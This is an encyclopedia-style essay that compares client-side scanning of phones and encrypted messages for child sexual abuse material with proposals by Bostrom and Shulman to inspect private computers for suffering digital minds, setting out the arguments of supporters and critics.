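# Scanning Private Devices and Encrypted Messages for Abuse Material as a Precedent for Inspecting Private Simulations

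## How scanning works, and why it is compared with inspecting simulations

Content scanning is the automatic checking of photos, videos and messages for forbidden material. Internet companies have long done it on their own computers, and one of their main targets is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The practice became a public controversy as more services adopted encryption that prevents companies from reading their users' messages. Police and intelligence agencies have lobbied since 2018 for scanning on users' phones instead, and the debate intensified in 2021, when Apple became the first company to propose a concrete design. A few philosophers have raised a related question about the more distant future, asking whether anyone should check what private computers are running if a program could ever contain a being that suffers.

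### How a message travels

A photo sent through WhatsApp or iMessage goes first to the company's servers, which pass it on to the recipient's phone. Most services encrypt the photo (scramble it so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it) on its way to the server, and often again while it is stored. This protects it from eavesdroppers and people who steal stored data, but the company may still be able to see the photo. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Dropbox, which encrypts the files it stores but retains access to the key.

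End-to-end encryption leaves the keys only on the sender's and the recipient's devices. The sender's phone scrambles a photo before it leaves, the servers relay data they cannot read, and the recipient's phone unscrambles it. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, note that this shuts out the company itself, a curious employee, a hacker who breaks into the servers, and a government that asks the company to hand messages over. In its strict form, the guarantee is that an outsider should learn nothing about a message's content, not even its first letter or whether it contains a given word. By that standard, a scanner that reports a matching photo to an outsider has already revealed something about the message's content.

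Even when messages are encrypted, the company can usually still see who wrote to whom, when, and how large the file was (metadata, or data about a message rather than its content), and often profile pictures and group names. Kamara and colleagues report that WhatsApp was banning more than 300,000 accounts a month in 2021 on suspicion of sharing abuse material, based on such information. Encryption also doesn't prevent the recipient from showing the company what arrived.

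### Where a check can sit

Server-side scanning takes place on the company's own computers. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a report by fourteen computer scientists and security specialists, describes how it works. The company chooses a matching program and gives it to an organisation that keeps confirmed abuse material. That organisation sends back a list of the material's fingerprints. The server compares every upload with the list, human reviewers may look at the matches, and the company reports what they confirm. This suits the company because it has ample computing power and can keep its methods secret. But the server must be able to read the photos, which end-to-end encryption prevents.

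Client-side scanning moves the comparison to the user's device, where every photo is readable at some point, either before encryption or after decryption. The list arrives with an ordinary software update and the phone does the checking. A hit probably triggers a second automatic check on a server, then perhaps a human look, then a report. Some designs report to nobody outside. Levy and Robinson (2022), in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, suggest a program on a child's phone that would recognise a conversation taking a dangerous turn, warn the child, and encourage the child to report it. (Levy was then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Robinson held a similar post at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.)

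Few people dispute that client-side scanning leaves the encryption itself intact, but they disagree about how much the encryption then matters. Abelson and colleagues consider it irrelevant once a program has searched the message, and they add that a scanner on the phone could just as well search files that the user never meant to send. In *When PETs misbehave*, Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023) point out that if the scanner works, the absence of a report is also information, because it implies that the phone holds nothing on the scanner's list.

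### What a check can look for

Scanning is easiest for known material, meaning images that someone has already confirmed and listed. Hash matching finds these images by comparing hashes, which are short numerical fingerprints computed from files. A cryptographic hash changes completely with the smallest change to the file, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's long-established PhotoDNA, stays nearly the same when someone resizes or re-saves the picture. Because the list contains only hashes, a company can use it without possessing illegal images.

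Much of the American list comes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that serves as the national clearing house. Its analysts review an image or video at least three times before adding its fingerprint, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and by the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million fingerprints with 78 companies. Fingerprint matching finds a lot of abuse material because the same pictures circulate for years. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, and fewer than half were unique.

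Hash matching can't find new material, because new material isn't on any list. To find it, companies use a classifier, a program trained on examples of forbidden and innocent pictures so that it can classify pictures outside that training set. A person has looked at the picture behind a hash match, or at one very similar, whereas a classifier's flag rests only on the program's estimate. Both tools produce some false positives (innocent content that a detector flags).

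Grooming, an adult's approach to a child online with the aim of sexual abuse, is even harder to detect, because the evidence lies in a conversation and often in what the adult intends by it. Classifiers can check the text for risky language. They can also use behaviour. A new account that writes to many apparent children and is turned away by most of them looks suspicious, though Levy and Robinson concede that it could equally be spam. In 2021 Abelson and colleagues called detecting topic and intent in large amounts of text a hard problem. Language models have since become far better at interpreting text, but a model that interprets every word of a chat correctly may still misjudge the person who wrote it.

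### From a match to a police officer

If someone uploads a photo to an American storage service and its fingerprint matches the list, a moderator may open the photo to confirm the match, or the company's software may file a report without anyone looking. Federal law does not require companies to search for abuse material, but once they become aware of apparent abuse material, they must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline. The tipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025. Members of the public sent about 170,000 and companies sent the rest, with five companies accounting for more than three quarters of the total.

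NCMEC then tries to work out where the uploader is, adds any other relevant information it holds, and makes the report available to the police. These are usually police abroad, since 77% of the 2025 reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States. Most domestic reports go to one of the Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces, regional police units that investigate a case, hand it to a local force or close it.

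Whether the moderator opened the photo can determine whether police need a warrant to open it. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a federal appeals court held in 2016 that NCMEC counts as a governmental body or agent, so the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on searches by the state, applies to it. In 2021 another appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless someone at the company had viewed it first. Other courts accept a hash match in place of that viewing. *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah, 2024) describes how a detective may go to the trouble of getting a warrant, then open the file and find a tasteless meme that the office receives hundreds of times a year. NCMEC cannot easily fix this by telling companies what to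 look for, because a company that searches on its instructions might also become a government agent, which would turn its voluntary search into a warrantless government search.

Levy and Robinson report that in 2021 Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 industry reports and passed 20,038 of them to its own teams and local forces. Industry reports led to over 6,500 arrests or interviews under caution by British police, and over 8,700 children were made safer or taken out of danger. Levy and Robinson could not trace individual reports to convictions. The report totals are therefore a poor measure of the number of crimes, but the system clearly helps real children.

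### Suffering inside a computer

The comparison with child protection comes from philosophers. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively suggests that a society with digital minds would need to monitor privately owned computers, and that those minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. A child or a digital mind may have no way to call for help, and either can be harmed on private property where no outsider would notice.

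In this discussion, simulated suffering is suffering actually felt by a being that exists inside a computer program, if such beings are possible. "Simulated" describes how the being exists, not whether its pain is real. A film about torture, a game character that screams and a chatbot that writes that it is in agony all depict suffering, but none of them has to involve anyone who feels anything. Bostrom and Shulman would allow a contented digital actor to play a grieving widow, as we allow human actors to, but not if the performance is so thorough that the actor's mind generates an inner character who really suffers.

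The reverse case is harder for an inspector, because a program might contain a suffering being and display nothing. An image scanner searches for records of child abuse that happened elsewhere, while someone inspecting a simulation would be looking for the victim.

Whether there could be such a victim is disputed. Bostrom and Shulman hold that the right computation would be conscious whether it ran on silicon or in a brain. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) examines a rival view, biological naturalism, which implies that the prevailing approaches based on computer chips will never produce consciousness. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, who gave a median probability of 90% that computer systems could in principle have subjective experience. As Caviola and Saad acknowledge, that figure should be discounted because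 people who take the idea seriously were probably overrepresented in the sample.

Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built a model that combines a person's confidence in the various theories of consciousness with the evidence about a given system. For current language models, it gave probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions. Chandaria and colleagues present this spread as a measure of how much the assumptions matter, and warn against reading it as a range of likely values. These probabilities are for experience of any kind, and a being could have experiences without ever suffering.

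### Three senses of precedent

Two proposals have drawn much of the criticism in the scanning dispute. In August 2021, Apple proposed that its devices check photos being backed up to iCloud, its storage service, against a list of fingerprints of known abuse images. Cryptography was meant to keep Apple from seeing anything that did not match.

In 2022 the European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that opponents nicknamed "Chat Control". It would let authorities issue detection orders, which would require a service to search for known or new abuse material, or for grooming. The proposal did not exempt services with end-to-end encryption.

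Neither proposal concerned simulations, but both can serve as precedents for inspecting private computation (programs that a person runs, unseen by others, on hardware they own or rent). "Precedent" can mean several things here.

Client-side scanning is a precedent in a technical sense because it tests what engineers can build. It is meant to expose forbidden content and leave everything else private. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an automated inspector that would examine a computer in full, report only whether a crime is taking place, and then discard its memories of the inspection. If nobody can make the simpler search work for photographs, such an inspector looks doubtful, and specialists disagree about the simpler search. Levy and Robinson found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations, while Abelson and colleagues found no design that would help the police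 substantially without undue risk to everyone else. Better engineering also would not supply the examples an inspector needs. Hash matching depends on confirmed examples, and nobody has a confirmed example of simulated suffering, so an inspector would have to start with something like a classifier and no agreed cases to train it on.

Legal precedent concerns what courts allow. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider point out that police in liberal societies must normally show a judge evidence before they tap someone's phone line, whereas client-side scanning runs on every device without suspicion or a warrant. European courts ask whether an intrusion is necessary and proportionate. A judge considering a law on inspecting home computers would probably turn first to rulings on phones and messages, but might decide that they don't apply, for instance because they concerned laws protecting children rather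 than programs.

The political sense of precedent is looser, because no legislature has to follow another's decisions or its own earlier ones. The history of encryption suggests that a defeated proposal may return in another form. The United States government gave up its restrictions on strong encryption in 1999 after years of argument, but police and intelligence agencies revived the demand for access in the 2010s. When experts and campaigners resisted that too, legislators turned to client-side scanning. A proposal may also return for another kind of machine, and *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) already considers what the Commission's proposal would mean for people's dealings with robots.

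Preventing child abuse is also about as favourable a cause as advocates of scanning could have, since almost nobody tolerates such abuse. Voters who refuse phone searches meant to prevent it seem unlikely to allow inspections of their computers to protect beings that may not exist, and even voters who accept the phone searches might refuse the inspections. Governments have given little sign of which way they would lean. In 2025 Caviola and Saad knew of none that had a plan for the arrival of digital minds.

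## The case for looking inside private devices and computers

People who want phones scanned for abuse material and people who want computers inspected for suffering minds rely on much the same argument:

1. The harm is grave.
2. The victims usually cannot report it.
3. The evidence lies in private digital space.
4. A search could find it at a tolerable cost to everyone else.
5. Anyone who can prevent grave harm at a tolerable cost ought to do so.

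So someone owes it to the victims to look. The moral principle in the fifth line is close to that of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material online and works to have it removed. The IWF's *Europe in ‘last chance saloon’* argues that if the means exist to stop known abuse images from spreading, "we should do so without delay".

### The harm, and why victims stay silent

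Child sexual abuse can damage people for life. Levy and Robinson cite British research that found rates of self-harm as high as 49% among adult survivors in treatment, and a risk of attempted suicide up to six times that of the general population.

Pictures of abuse do further damage because they keep circulating after the abuse stops. In a 2017 survey of survivors by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, 69% worried that someone who had seen the pictures would recognise them, and 30% said someone had. Survivors who answer such surveys may not be typical, but the fear is well founded. The Phoenix 11, a group of survivors whose abuse was recorded, have described living in constant fear that the recordings were still spreading.

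Child-protection groups argue that victims have lost privacy too. In a spring 2026 letter, presented in Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA*, more than 245 organisations described every viewing and sharing of an abuse image as a fresh violation of the child's dignity and privacy. On this view, a ban on scanning protects the privacy of people who send messages but not that of the child in the image.

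Most messaging services could let users report abuse, and Levy and Robinson call it ridiculous that many don't offer even that. But they don't think reporting can replace scanning. A groomed child may not report abuse because they are ashamed, afraid of the abuser, or worried about getting into trouble with the police. Some children don't realise they are being abused until serious harm has happened. And when two offenders trade pictures, neither wants to report it.

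Levy and Robinson complain that the public debate has concentrated on this last case. They separate seven kinds of harm:

- Two young people willingly exchange nude pictures of themselves.
- People with no sexual interest in children pass on an abuse video in outrage or as a bad joke.
- Offenders trade abuse material with each other.
- An offender grooms a child, to obtain pictures or to arrange a meeting.
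- Two offenders reassure each other that their behaviour is normal and exchange advice.
- Offenders do the same in groups, which call for different methods of detection.
- An offender pays to watch and direct abuse as it happens.

These cases call for different responses. British police can record the teenagers' exchange as an offence and close the case without prosecuting anyone. People who forward a video in outrage often believe they are helping to find the child, so Levy and Robinson would send them an educational message first. If a child's abuse is being streamed, someone needs to go to the child's house.

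### Why advocates want the content itself

A less intrusive option would be to look for suspicious patterns in metadata rather than message contents. Levy and Robinson think this would fail in most of the seven cases. A spammer stands out because he has to contact thousands of people, but a groomer may contact only a few and works hard to look like an ordinary friend.

A warning based on metadata also gives the police little to act on. Levy and Robinson imagine a tip that reads, "Our AI says Person X is probably involved in something dodgy". No judge should grant a search warrant on that. If one did, the police would have to gather the missing evidence by following the suspect, searching the home or breaking into the phone, all of which are more intrusive than having a moderator read part of one conversation. Reading the conversation might also clear the suspect. This is a good argument against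 using metadata as a basis for arrests, but a weaker one against using it to close accounts, which doesn't require a judge.

Advocates also point to the drop in reports when scanning stops. According to the IWF's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025), reports of abuse material fell by 6.9 million, or about 40%, in a year after Meta introduced end-to-end encryption on Messenger in December 2023. The IWF also cites a survey of more than 30,000 online offenders by the Finnish group Protect Children, in which 37% said they had first contacted children through end-to-end encrypted apps.

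The fall in reports is good evidence that companies now detect less abuse, but weaker evidence of how many children lose help, because reports vary so much in value. Levy and Robinson believe that around three million reports came from material that went viral, as one abuse video did, mostly because outraged people passed it on. The British arrests and rescues that followed industry reports in 2021 are better evidence of what is at stake, but nobody knows how many of those cases depended on scanning private messages.

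### How Levy and Robinson would search

Levy and Robinson consider four ways to compare a photo on a phone with a list of known abuse material. The methods differ in who computes the photo's fingerprint and who holds the list.

| Design | What a server learns about an innocent photo | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The phone computes the fingerprint and checks it | Nothing | The list sits on the phone, where outsiders may extract it |
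| The phone computes the fingerprint and a server checks it | The fingerprint | A dishonest server could work out which pictures people share |
| The phone and a server do the work jointly | Almost nothing | In 2022 it took too much computing power for perceptual hashes |
| Several servers work jointly on an encrypted copy | At most the fingerprint, if the servers do not collude | Messages may take longer to send |

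The joint methods use cryptography that lets several computers calculate a result together without seeing each other's data. A phone can also run a classifier to look for new abuse material, or a language model to look for grooming.

Levy and Robinson work through a grooming case on an imaginary service. If an account contacted 100 apparent children at once and 95 refused, it could no longer contact anyone. A more patient offender would get past this check and start a conversation. A language model on the child's phone would look for signs of grooming. If it found any, it would warn the child and suggest a report, but nothing would leave the phone unless the child agreed.

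If the offender then sent a known abuse image, the software would automatically end the conversation, show the child an explanation, and send the exchange to a moderator. The company would learn from the matching step that the account had sent a listed image, but not which one. The charities that keep the list would learn which image was sent without learning who sent it. If the offender made threats instead, the phone would block further messages unless the child chose to allow them.

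The same exercise gives a weaker case for client-side scanning when applied to viral videos. Levy and Robinson suggest that limiting forwarding, scanning public areas, and showing on-phone warnings about apparent nude images of children might be enough. They could not say how much matching against a list on the phone would add. So even in their account, the case for client-side scanning depends on which harm it is meant to prevent.

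### Their answers to the objections

Critics worry that someone could make an innocent picture that triggers a match and send it to an enemy. Levy and Robinson reply that a match normally has to pass a company moderator, then NCMEC, then the police before anyone is investigated. These checks are reassuring where all three take place, but some companies skip the moderator.

A government might also add political images to the list. Levy and Robinson propose that child-protection charities in several countries agree on one list and publish a cryptographic summary of it, which would change if anyone altered a single entry. Phones would not use a list that did not match the summary. The charities would also audit each other's entries, and the law would have to let them check each other's illegal images. This would make secret tampering much harder, though the public would still have to trust the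 charities somewhat. The scheme would not stop a legislature from openly widening the list.

Offenders may disable the scanner. Levy and Robinson accept that this is a problem when offenders trade pictures with each other. It matters much less in grooming, because the child's phone also runs the scanner and the child has no reason to tamper with it. They also expect scanning to catch people early in their offending, when they take fewer precautions.

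Another objection is that a phone should serve its owner, not inform on them. Levy and Robinson answer that antivirus and fraud-detection programs already inspect users' data and sometimes incriminate them. They add that scanning also benefits users, since it can keep abuse images from reaching them and warn children before they send a picture they will regret. The comparison with antivirus software is only partly convincing, because most people install it to protect themselves, and few would install a program whose main purpose was to report them.

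The deepest disagreement is over what encryption should guarantee. Levy and Robinson concede that any scanner leaks something by the strict standard, under which outsiders learn nothing about a message, but they consider that standard unsuitable for a mass-market service whose users also expect safety. They cite as evidence a 2021 survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries by ECPAT, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. More than 75% considered detecting abuse at least as important as their own privacy. This shows broad sympathy for the aim, but not that people would accept a particular scanner on their phones. Someone who values privacy and detection equally could still reject a scanner that did badly on privacy.

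### What child-protection groups ask for

The IWF favours upload prevention, a narrower scheme than Levy and Robinson's. Before encrypting a photo, the phone checks its hash against the IWF's list of known abuse images, and doesn't send the photo if it matches. The IWF compares this with the checks that encrypted apps already run to block malware or preview links. At least two people review each image before it goes on the list.

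Upload prevention harms innocent users less than a scheme that sends their photos to a moderator, but it also does less for children. It would keep known pictures from spreading, which many survivors want. However, it can't detect new abuse, and blocking a picture without telling anyone doesn't help rescue a child.

The European Child Sexual Abuse Legislation Advocacy Group (ECLAG), a coalition of more than 80 organisations whose steering group includes the IWF and ECPAT, wants more than hash matching. Its *Enabling Child Sexual Abuse Detection in E2EE Spaces* (2025) also recommends classifiers to find unreported cases and behaviour analysis to detect grooming. In November 2025, ECLAG (2025) welcomed a proposal to keep voluntary scanning legal but also called for mandatory duties.

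The argument became more urgent when the European Union's temporary permission for voluntary scanning lapsed on 3 April 2026. Shortly before the lapse, ECLAG (2026) argued that public reports and police work could never find as much as scanning does. It added that companies had scanned for over a decade with no evidence of widespread false positives or wrongful prosecutions. But companies have the longest experience with hash matching on servers, so their record is weaker evidence about grooming detectors or scanners on phones.

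These groups don't all ask for the same law. The IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026), published two days before the lapse, asked for a law that enables voluntary detection, without ECLAG's emphasis on compulsion. Murphy's *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules* (2026) reported that the Irish Children's Rights Alliance urged Ireland in July to use its EU presidency to secure permanent rules that also respect privacy. The EU renewed the permission later that month but exempted encrypted messaging, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026).

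The IWF responded with a campaign in Brussels on 14 September. *The petition no one would sign* presents a mock petition to make child sexual abuse easier to spread, which the IWF hopes nobody would sign, and urges readers to ask their members of the European Parliament to support the proposed permanent law. According to the campaign, this law would allow detection only where there is a significant risk of abuse and after independent authorisation, and people would review whatever the software flagged. Review should prevent many false accusations, but a stranger would still see an innocent person's private picture if the software wrongly flagged it.

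In 2023, activists and survivors brought the European Parliament a petition for such laws with more than 500,000 signatures. The Finnish singer Scharliina, who survived abuse as a child, performed at the event and told reporters that children now face an online playground with no safety rules, according to Euronews' *Activists hand over 540000 strong petition on online child abuse* (2023).

### Minds hidden inside a computer

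Bostrom and Shulman make a parallel argument about digital minds, though they put their propositions forward "very tentatively."

They begin from the claim that people who create an AI have a duty to consider its welfare if it has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. Someone could create such a mind on a private computer, imprison it, copy it against its will, torment it and delete it, and nobody outside would notice. This is their reason for wanting society to monitor any private computer that could house these minds, and to set up something like child-protection services for them. (They also list other reasons for monitoring, such as piracy and dangerous AIs.)

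The amount of suffering could be very large. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running a program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once, and that a mind on a faster computer lives through more subjective time per hour. If so, a hundred copies running a thousand times faster than a human mind would together live through about 270 subjective years in a day.

The owner of a digital mind might be able to design it to feel worse pain than any animal can, and to make that pain last. That possibility weakens one objection to inspecting private computers, which is that people can already torture animals in secret and no government inspects every shed. Some people who want protection for digital minds therefore regard the problem as urgent, and want to work on it now in case society settles into arrangements that it can't later undo. They admit that enforcement is unsolved. Preventing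 all such abuse seems to require intensive monitoring, which would threaten privacy and could give whoever ran it a dangerous amount of power.

Bostrom and Shulman's automated inspector is a sketch of how monitoring might spare people's privacy. It would work in five steps:

1. The inspector, itself a digital mind, gets full access to the computer.
2. It examines what is running there and judges whether a crime is taking place.
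3. It reports that verdict to the outside.
4. It discards its memories of everything else it saw.
5. Its source code may be public, so that the owner and the authorities can both check how it works.

Levy and Robinson's joint computations are designed to protect privacy by keeping the photo hidden from every server. The inspector has access to everything, so the owner has to trust that it won't retain what it sees.

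Publishing the inspector's code would help only if people could understand it and the owner could confirm that the inspector on the machine was running it. Bostrom and Shulman raise a similar difficulty about "treaty bots", AIs that rival powers might build together to enforce an agreement. The plan fails if one side can hide a function in the bot from the other. They also warn that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide.

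The inspector may also have interests of its own. Bostrom and Shulman hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not work without giving it. An inspector with that capacity would have to agree to the job, including the repeated loss of its memories.

### How much of the argument carries over

Private simulations could involve harm as grave as child abuse only if digital minds can suffer. That depends on unresolved questions about consciousness, whereas children's capacity to suffer is not in doubt. A small chance of enormous suffering might still justify some precautions, but it is a much weaker reason to search someone's home computer than a known crime against a child.

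The problem of victims' silence applies more easily to simulations, and may be worse there. A program on a disconnected computer cannot contact anyone, whereas a child can sometimes reach a teacher or a helpline. But children stay silent largely out of fear and shame, while engineers could give some digital minds a protected way to call for help. These calls would be hard to interpret, because a program that feels nothing could make them too. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that someone could engineer a miserable mind to approve of its own existence.

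The whole crime could happen on a private device, so the evidence would be there. But an inspector could read every line of a program and still not know whether anyone was suffering. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that existing learning algorithms, given control of a virtual animal, could pass the behavioural tests for animal pain, such as protecting an injured limb and looking for a virtual painkiller. They accept that such a program might still lack some internal feature that matters. They also point out that what is good for an AI may be very different from what is good for a human, so we might not recognise mistreatment when we saw it.

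Levy and Robinson's claim that scanning does tolerable harm to users is hard to extend to private simulations. They can limit the harm because a phone can compare a photo with a list of confirmed images, and a human reviewer can usually recognise the crime. A search for suffering minds has neither advantage today. It would have to examine far more of what people do on their computers, and a person checking the result could be as uncertain as the original inspector.

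The duty to look also falls on different people for simulations than for messages. A messaging company profits from the service an offender uses and already controls the software, so asking it to help is natural. When a simulation runs on a home computer, the owner may be the creator, the only operator and the abuser. Bostrom and Shulman assign duties to society as well as to creators, which leaves the state as the most likely inspector.

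Child-protection services are an awkward model for monitoring private computers. Social workers usually visit a family because a teacher, doctor or neighbour has raised a concern, and they don't search every home in case a child is suffering. Under the same rule, inspectors could open a computer when they had some evidence of a victim inside. Bostrom and Shulman's case for monitoring goes further because they fear that no such evidence would get out. How often evidence would get out depends on whether digital minds can contact anyone, and on how much the people around the owner, or a company renting out the hardware, could notice.

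## The case against scanning private devices

Most opponents of device scanning accept that child abuse is grave and that its victims often can't report it, but they deny that anyone can search for the evidence without unacceptable harm to everyone else. The most detailed version of their case is still *Bugs in our Pockets*, a 2021 report by Abelson and colleagues, including the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest. The report treats client-side scanning as a form of wiretapping and concludes that countries that prohibit bulk interception must prohibit bulk scanning too.

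### Stored files as well as messages

Earlier proposals to weaken encryption would have exposed what people sent to each other. A scanner on a phone can also reach things its owner never sends, such as notes and photos. A company may set the scanner to check only outgoing pictures, but Abelson and colleagues argue that a minimal change would make it report any file on the device. They therefore consider scanning a greater threat to privacy than the earlier proposals.

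Levy and Robinson expect messaging companies to put the scanner inside their own apps. Phones generally stop one app from reading another's data, so the scanner could check a photo as it is sent without seeing most of the phone's other data. This is a good safeguard for messaging apps, but it doesn't help if the scanner is part of the operating system, where it could copy all the phone's data, record passwords and turn on the microphone.

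Abelson and colleagues judge whether a space is private by its intended use, regardless of who owns the hardware. A home file server and an encrypted messaging app both count as private. By the same test, a simulation on a rented computer would be private if the renter meant to keep the simulation to themselves.

### Searching people nobody suspects

Police in the United States must persuade a judge before they can tap a phone, and the average tap cost $119,000 in 2020. Abelson and colleagues see this expense as a protection because it discourages police from searching people without a good reason. Client-side scanning makes each search cheap and runs it on everyone.

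They also apply principles for police access to phones, which a group of former officials, academics and industry figures wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, in 2019. One principle requires legal authorisation, such as a warrant, before anyone uses the capability. Another requires that the capability be impractical to use for mass surveillance. A scanner that runs on every phone violates the first principle as soon as it is switched on. It violates the second because its target list needs regular updates, and any update could add a new kind of target.

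Supporters can reply that some investigations would never begin if police had to name a suspect before anyone scanned. Levy and Robinson note that a company's report sometimes leads to a completely new investigation. Companies have also searched their own servers for years without suspecting anyone in particular. Abelson and colleagues think servers are different because customers agree to the company's rules when they register, whereas a phone is the customer's own space. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a search that people tolerate on a company's computer is wrong on their own device.

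### A list that users cannot check

A phone's owner cannot look at the abuse images on the list, and the fingerprints don't reveal which images they were made from. If a government pressed the people who maintain the list to add photos of a religious leader, the owner could not tell. Classifiers have the same problem. Their training images must stay secret, and often the classifier itself must too, because outsiders can sometimes recover training images from it. Abelson and colleagues conclude that a scanner cannot be open to public scrutiny while this material stays secret.

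The best reply is Levy and Robinson's plan for a single list that the charities agree on and third parties can audit. Levy and Robinson consider it sensible to assume that someone who helps manage these databases has a sexual interest in children. Outside auditors are a good protection against one such person.

These safeguards offer less protection against governments that cooperate. Abelson and colleagues ask what a company should do if Russia and Belarus jointly submit a list of material to detect. The company could refuse, but users would then depend on its willingness to do so, and Apple has given way to both Russia and China on other matters.

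### A new way into the phone

Like all software, scanners contain bugs that attackers can exploit. Abelson and colleagues give the example of Green Dam, a program that China required on every PC sold in the country from 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. It was so badly written that any website its users visited could take over their computers.

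An attacker who can corrupt a trusted part of the system may not need a bug. French and Dutch police broke into Encrochat, a chat app popular with drug dealers, by taking control of its update server and sending out an altered version. Criminals or a foreign government could try the same with a scanner installed on a billion phones.

Abusers can also be people the user lives with. Some scanners detect nudity and alert a parent, which could reveal that a teenager is gay before they choose to say so. Most threats to children come from people they know, so the adult who receives the alert may be the one threatening the child.

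Levy and Robinson accept that a scanner adds complicated code to a phone, and that this code must handle pictures from strangers. But they expect the company's usual programmers to write and update it to the same standard as the rest of the app, and they point out that antivirus programs already have more powerful access to people's devices. They call the claim that governments would insert their own code "facile".

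This is persuasive for an app that a large company maintains well, but less so when the app runs on an old phone. Many Android manufacturers stop issuing security updates for models they no longer sell, so the scanner keeps running on phones that attackers already know how to break into.

### What "nothing found" tells the state

Balsa and Shvartzshnaider object even to a scanner that works. They use contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows as the norms of a setting allow. A patient's records may properly go to a hospital that wants to improve care, but selling them to an advertiser would break the norm. Each norm includes a condition on the flow, called a "transmission principle". For wiretaps in liberal societies, that condition is a warrant.

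Client-side scanning removes the condition. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider argue that information flows from every citizen to the police, even when a phone sends no report, because the absence of a report is also informative.

A missing report reveals more when the scanner is looking for something common. Suppose one phone in 1,000 holds listed images, and the scanner detects nine out of ten of those phones. A missing report then lowers the chance that a particular phone holds such images from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, so the police learn very little about an owner they had no reason to suspect. But if the scanner looked for a banned pamphlet that half the population owned, a missing report would lower the chance from 50% to about 9%, and the government could sort its citizens into likely readers and likely non-readers. The objection is therefore much stronger against a search for something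 common than against a search for abuse images.

Balsa and Shvartzshnaider call scanning a *prima facie* violation, which further argument might still justify. They acknowledge that contextual integrity favours existing norms, and that breaking a norm can be good if it no longer serves its purpose. Whether a breach is justified depends on who gains and who loses, which moral and political values are at stake, and whether the new flow of information serves the purpose of the setting. They don't work through these questions for client-side scanning. A supporter of scanning could argue that the warrant rule, applied to encrypted messages, leaves too many abused children unnoticed.

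### Broken promises and living-room cameras

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, opposed Apple's plan on the day Apple announced it. Apple had advertised the iPhone as private and called privacy a fundamental human right, and EFF argued that no company could keep that promise while scanning people's phones. It also predicted that governments would use these systems against dissidents and minorities. EFF and two other groups collected nearly 60,000 signatures against the plan, and EFF flew a plane over Apple's headquarters in protest during a product launch. Apple delayed the photo scanner and later withdrew it.

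The argument about promises is a good one against Apple, but a company that never promised privacy could scan without breaking a promise. EFF's prediction about dissidents applies to any company and has to be judged by how governments have used such systems.

*Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter to the European Union, makes a broader case. By 1 December 2026, it had 594 signatories from 34 countries, and signing required a PhD or equivalent. The letter isn't wholly independent of the 2021 report, since Vanessa Teague, who signed the letter, and Carmela Troncoso, a press contact for it, both co-wrote that report.

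The signatories argue that hash matching is much less precise and secure than its developers claimed, and that attackers could exploit it to make false accusations against hundreds of thousands of people. They see no prospect of error rates below a few percent for detecting new material and grooming, and errors at that rate would expose private information about millions of innocent people. Levy and Robinson cite private tests in which PhotoDNA produced about one false match in 50 billion. Those tests assumed that nobody was trying to fool it, so they don't measure how well it resists the attacks the signatories describe.

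The signatories compare client-side scanning to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes and sends the footage to the police. The comparison suits a grooming detector, which has to interpret whatever people write to each other, but is less fair to hash matching, which looks only for pictures already on a list.

These critics also expect scanning to inhibit people, especially teenagers, whose sexting they regard as a normal part of growing up. Like the European Parliament, they want scanning limited to suspects whom a judicial authority has identified. They are alarmed partly because they find the latest proposal ambiguous about encrypted services. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators had already provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content.

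### Would a perfect scanner be acceptable?

Some of the objections would disappear if a scanner never made a mistake, nobody could hack or secretly redirect it, and the public could verify its target list.

| Objection | Against a perfect scanner |
|---|---|
| It flags innocent people | Disappears |
| Attackers can use it to get into the phone | Disappears |
| Someone may secretly add to the list | Disappears |
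| It searches private space without suspicion | Remains |
| It makes the phone work against its owner | Remains |
| The absence of a report tells the state something | Remains, and grows, because a perfect scanner misses nothing |
| A legislature may openly widen the search | Remains |

Abelson and colleagues think any scanner on people's phones will be insecure, because too many people and organisations have to be trustworthy for it to work. They would therefore not accept that the first three are merely faults that better engineers could fix. Still, a supporter can hope to answer only those three of the seven with better technology.

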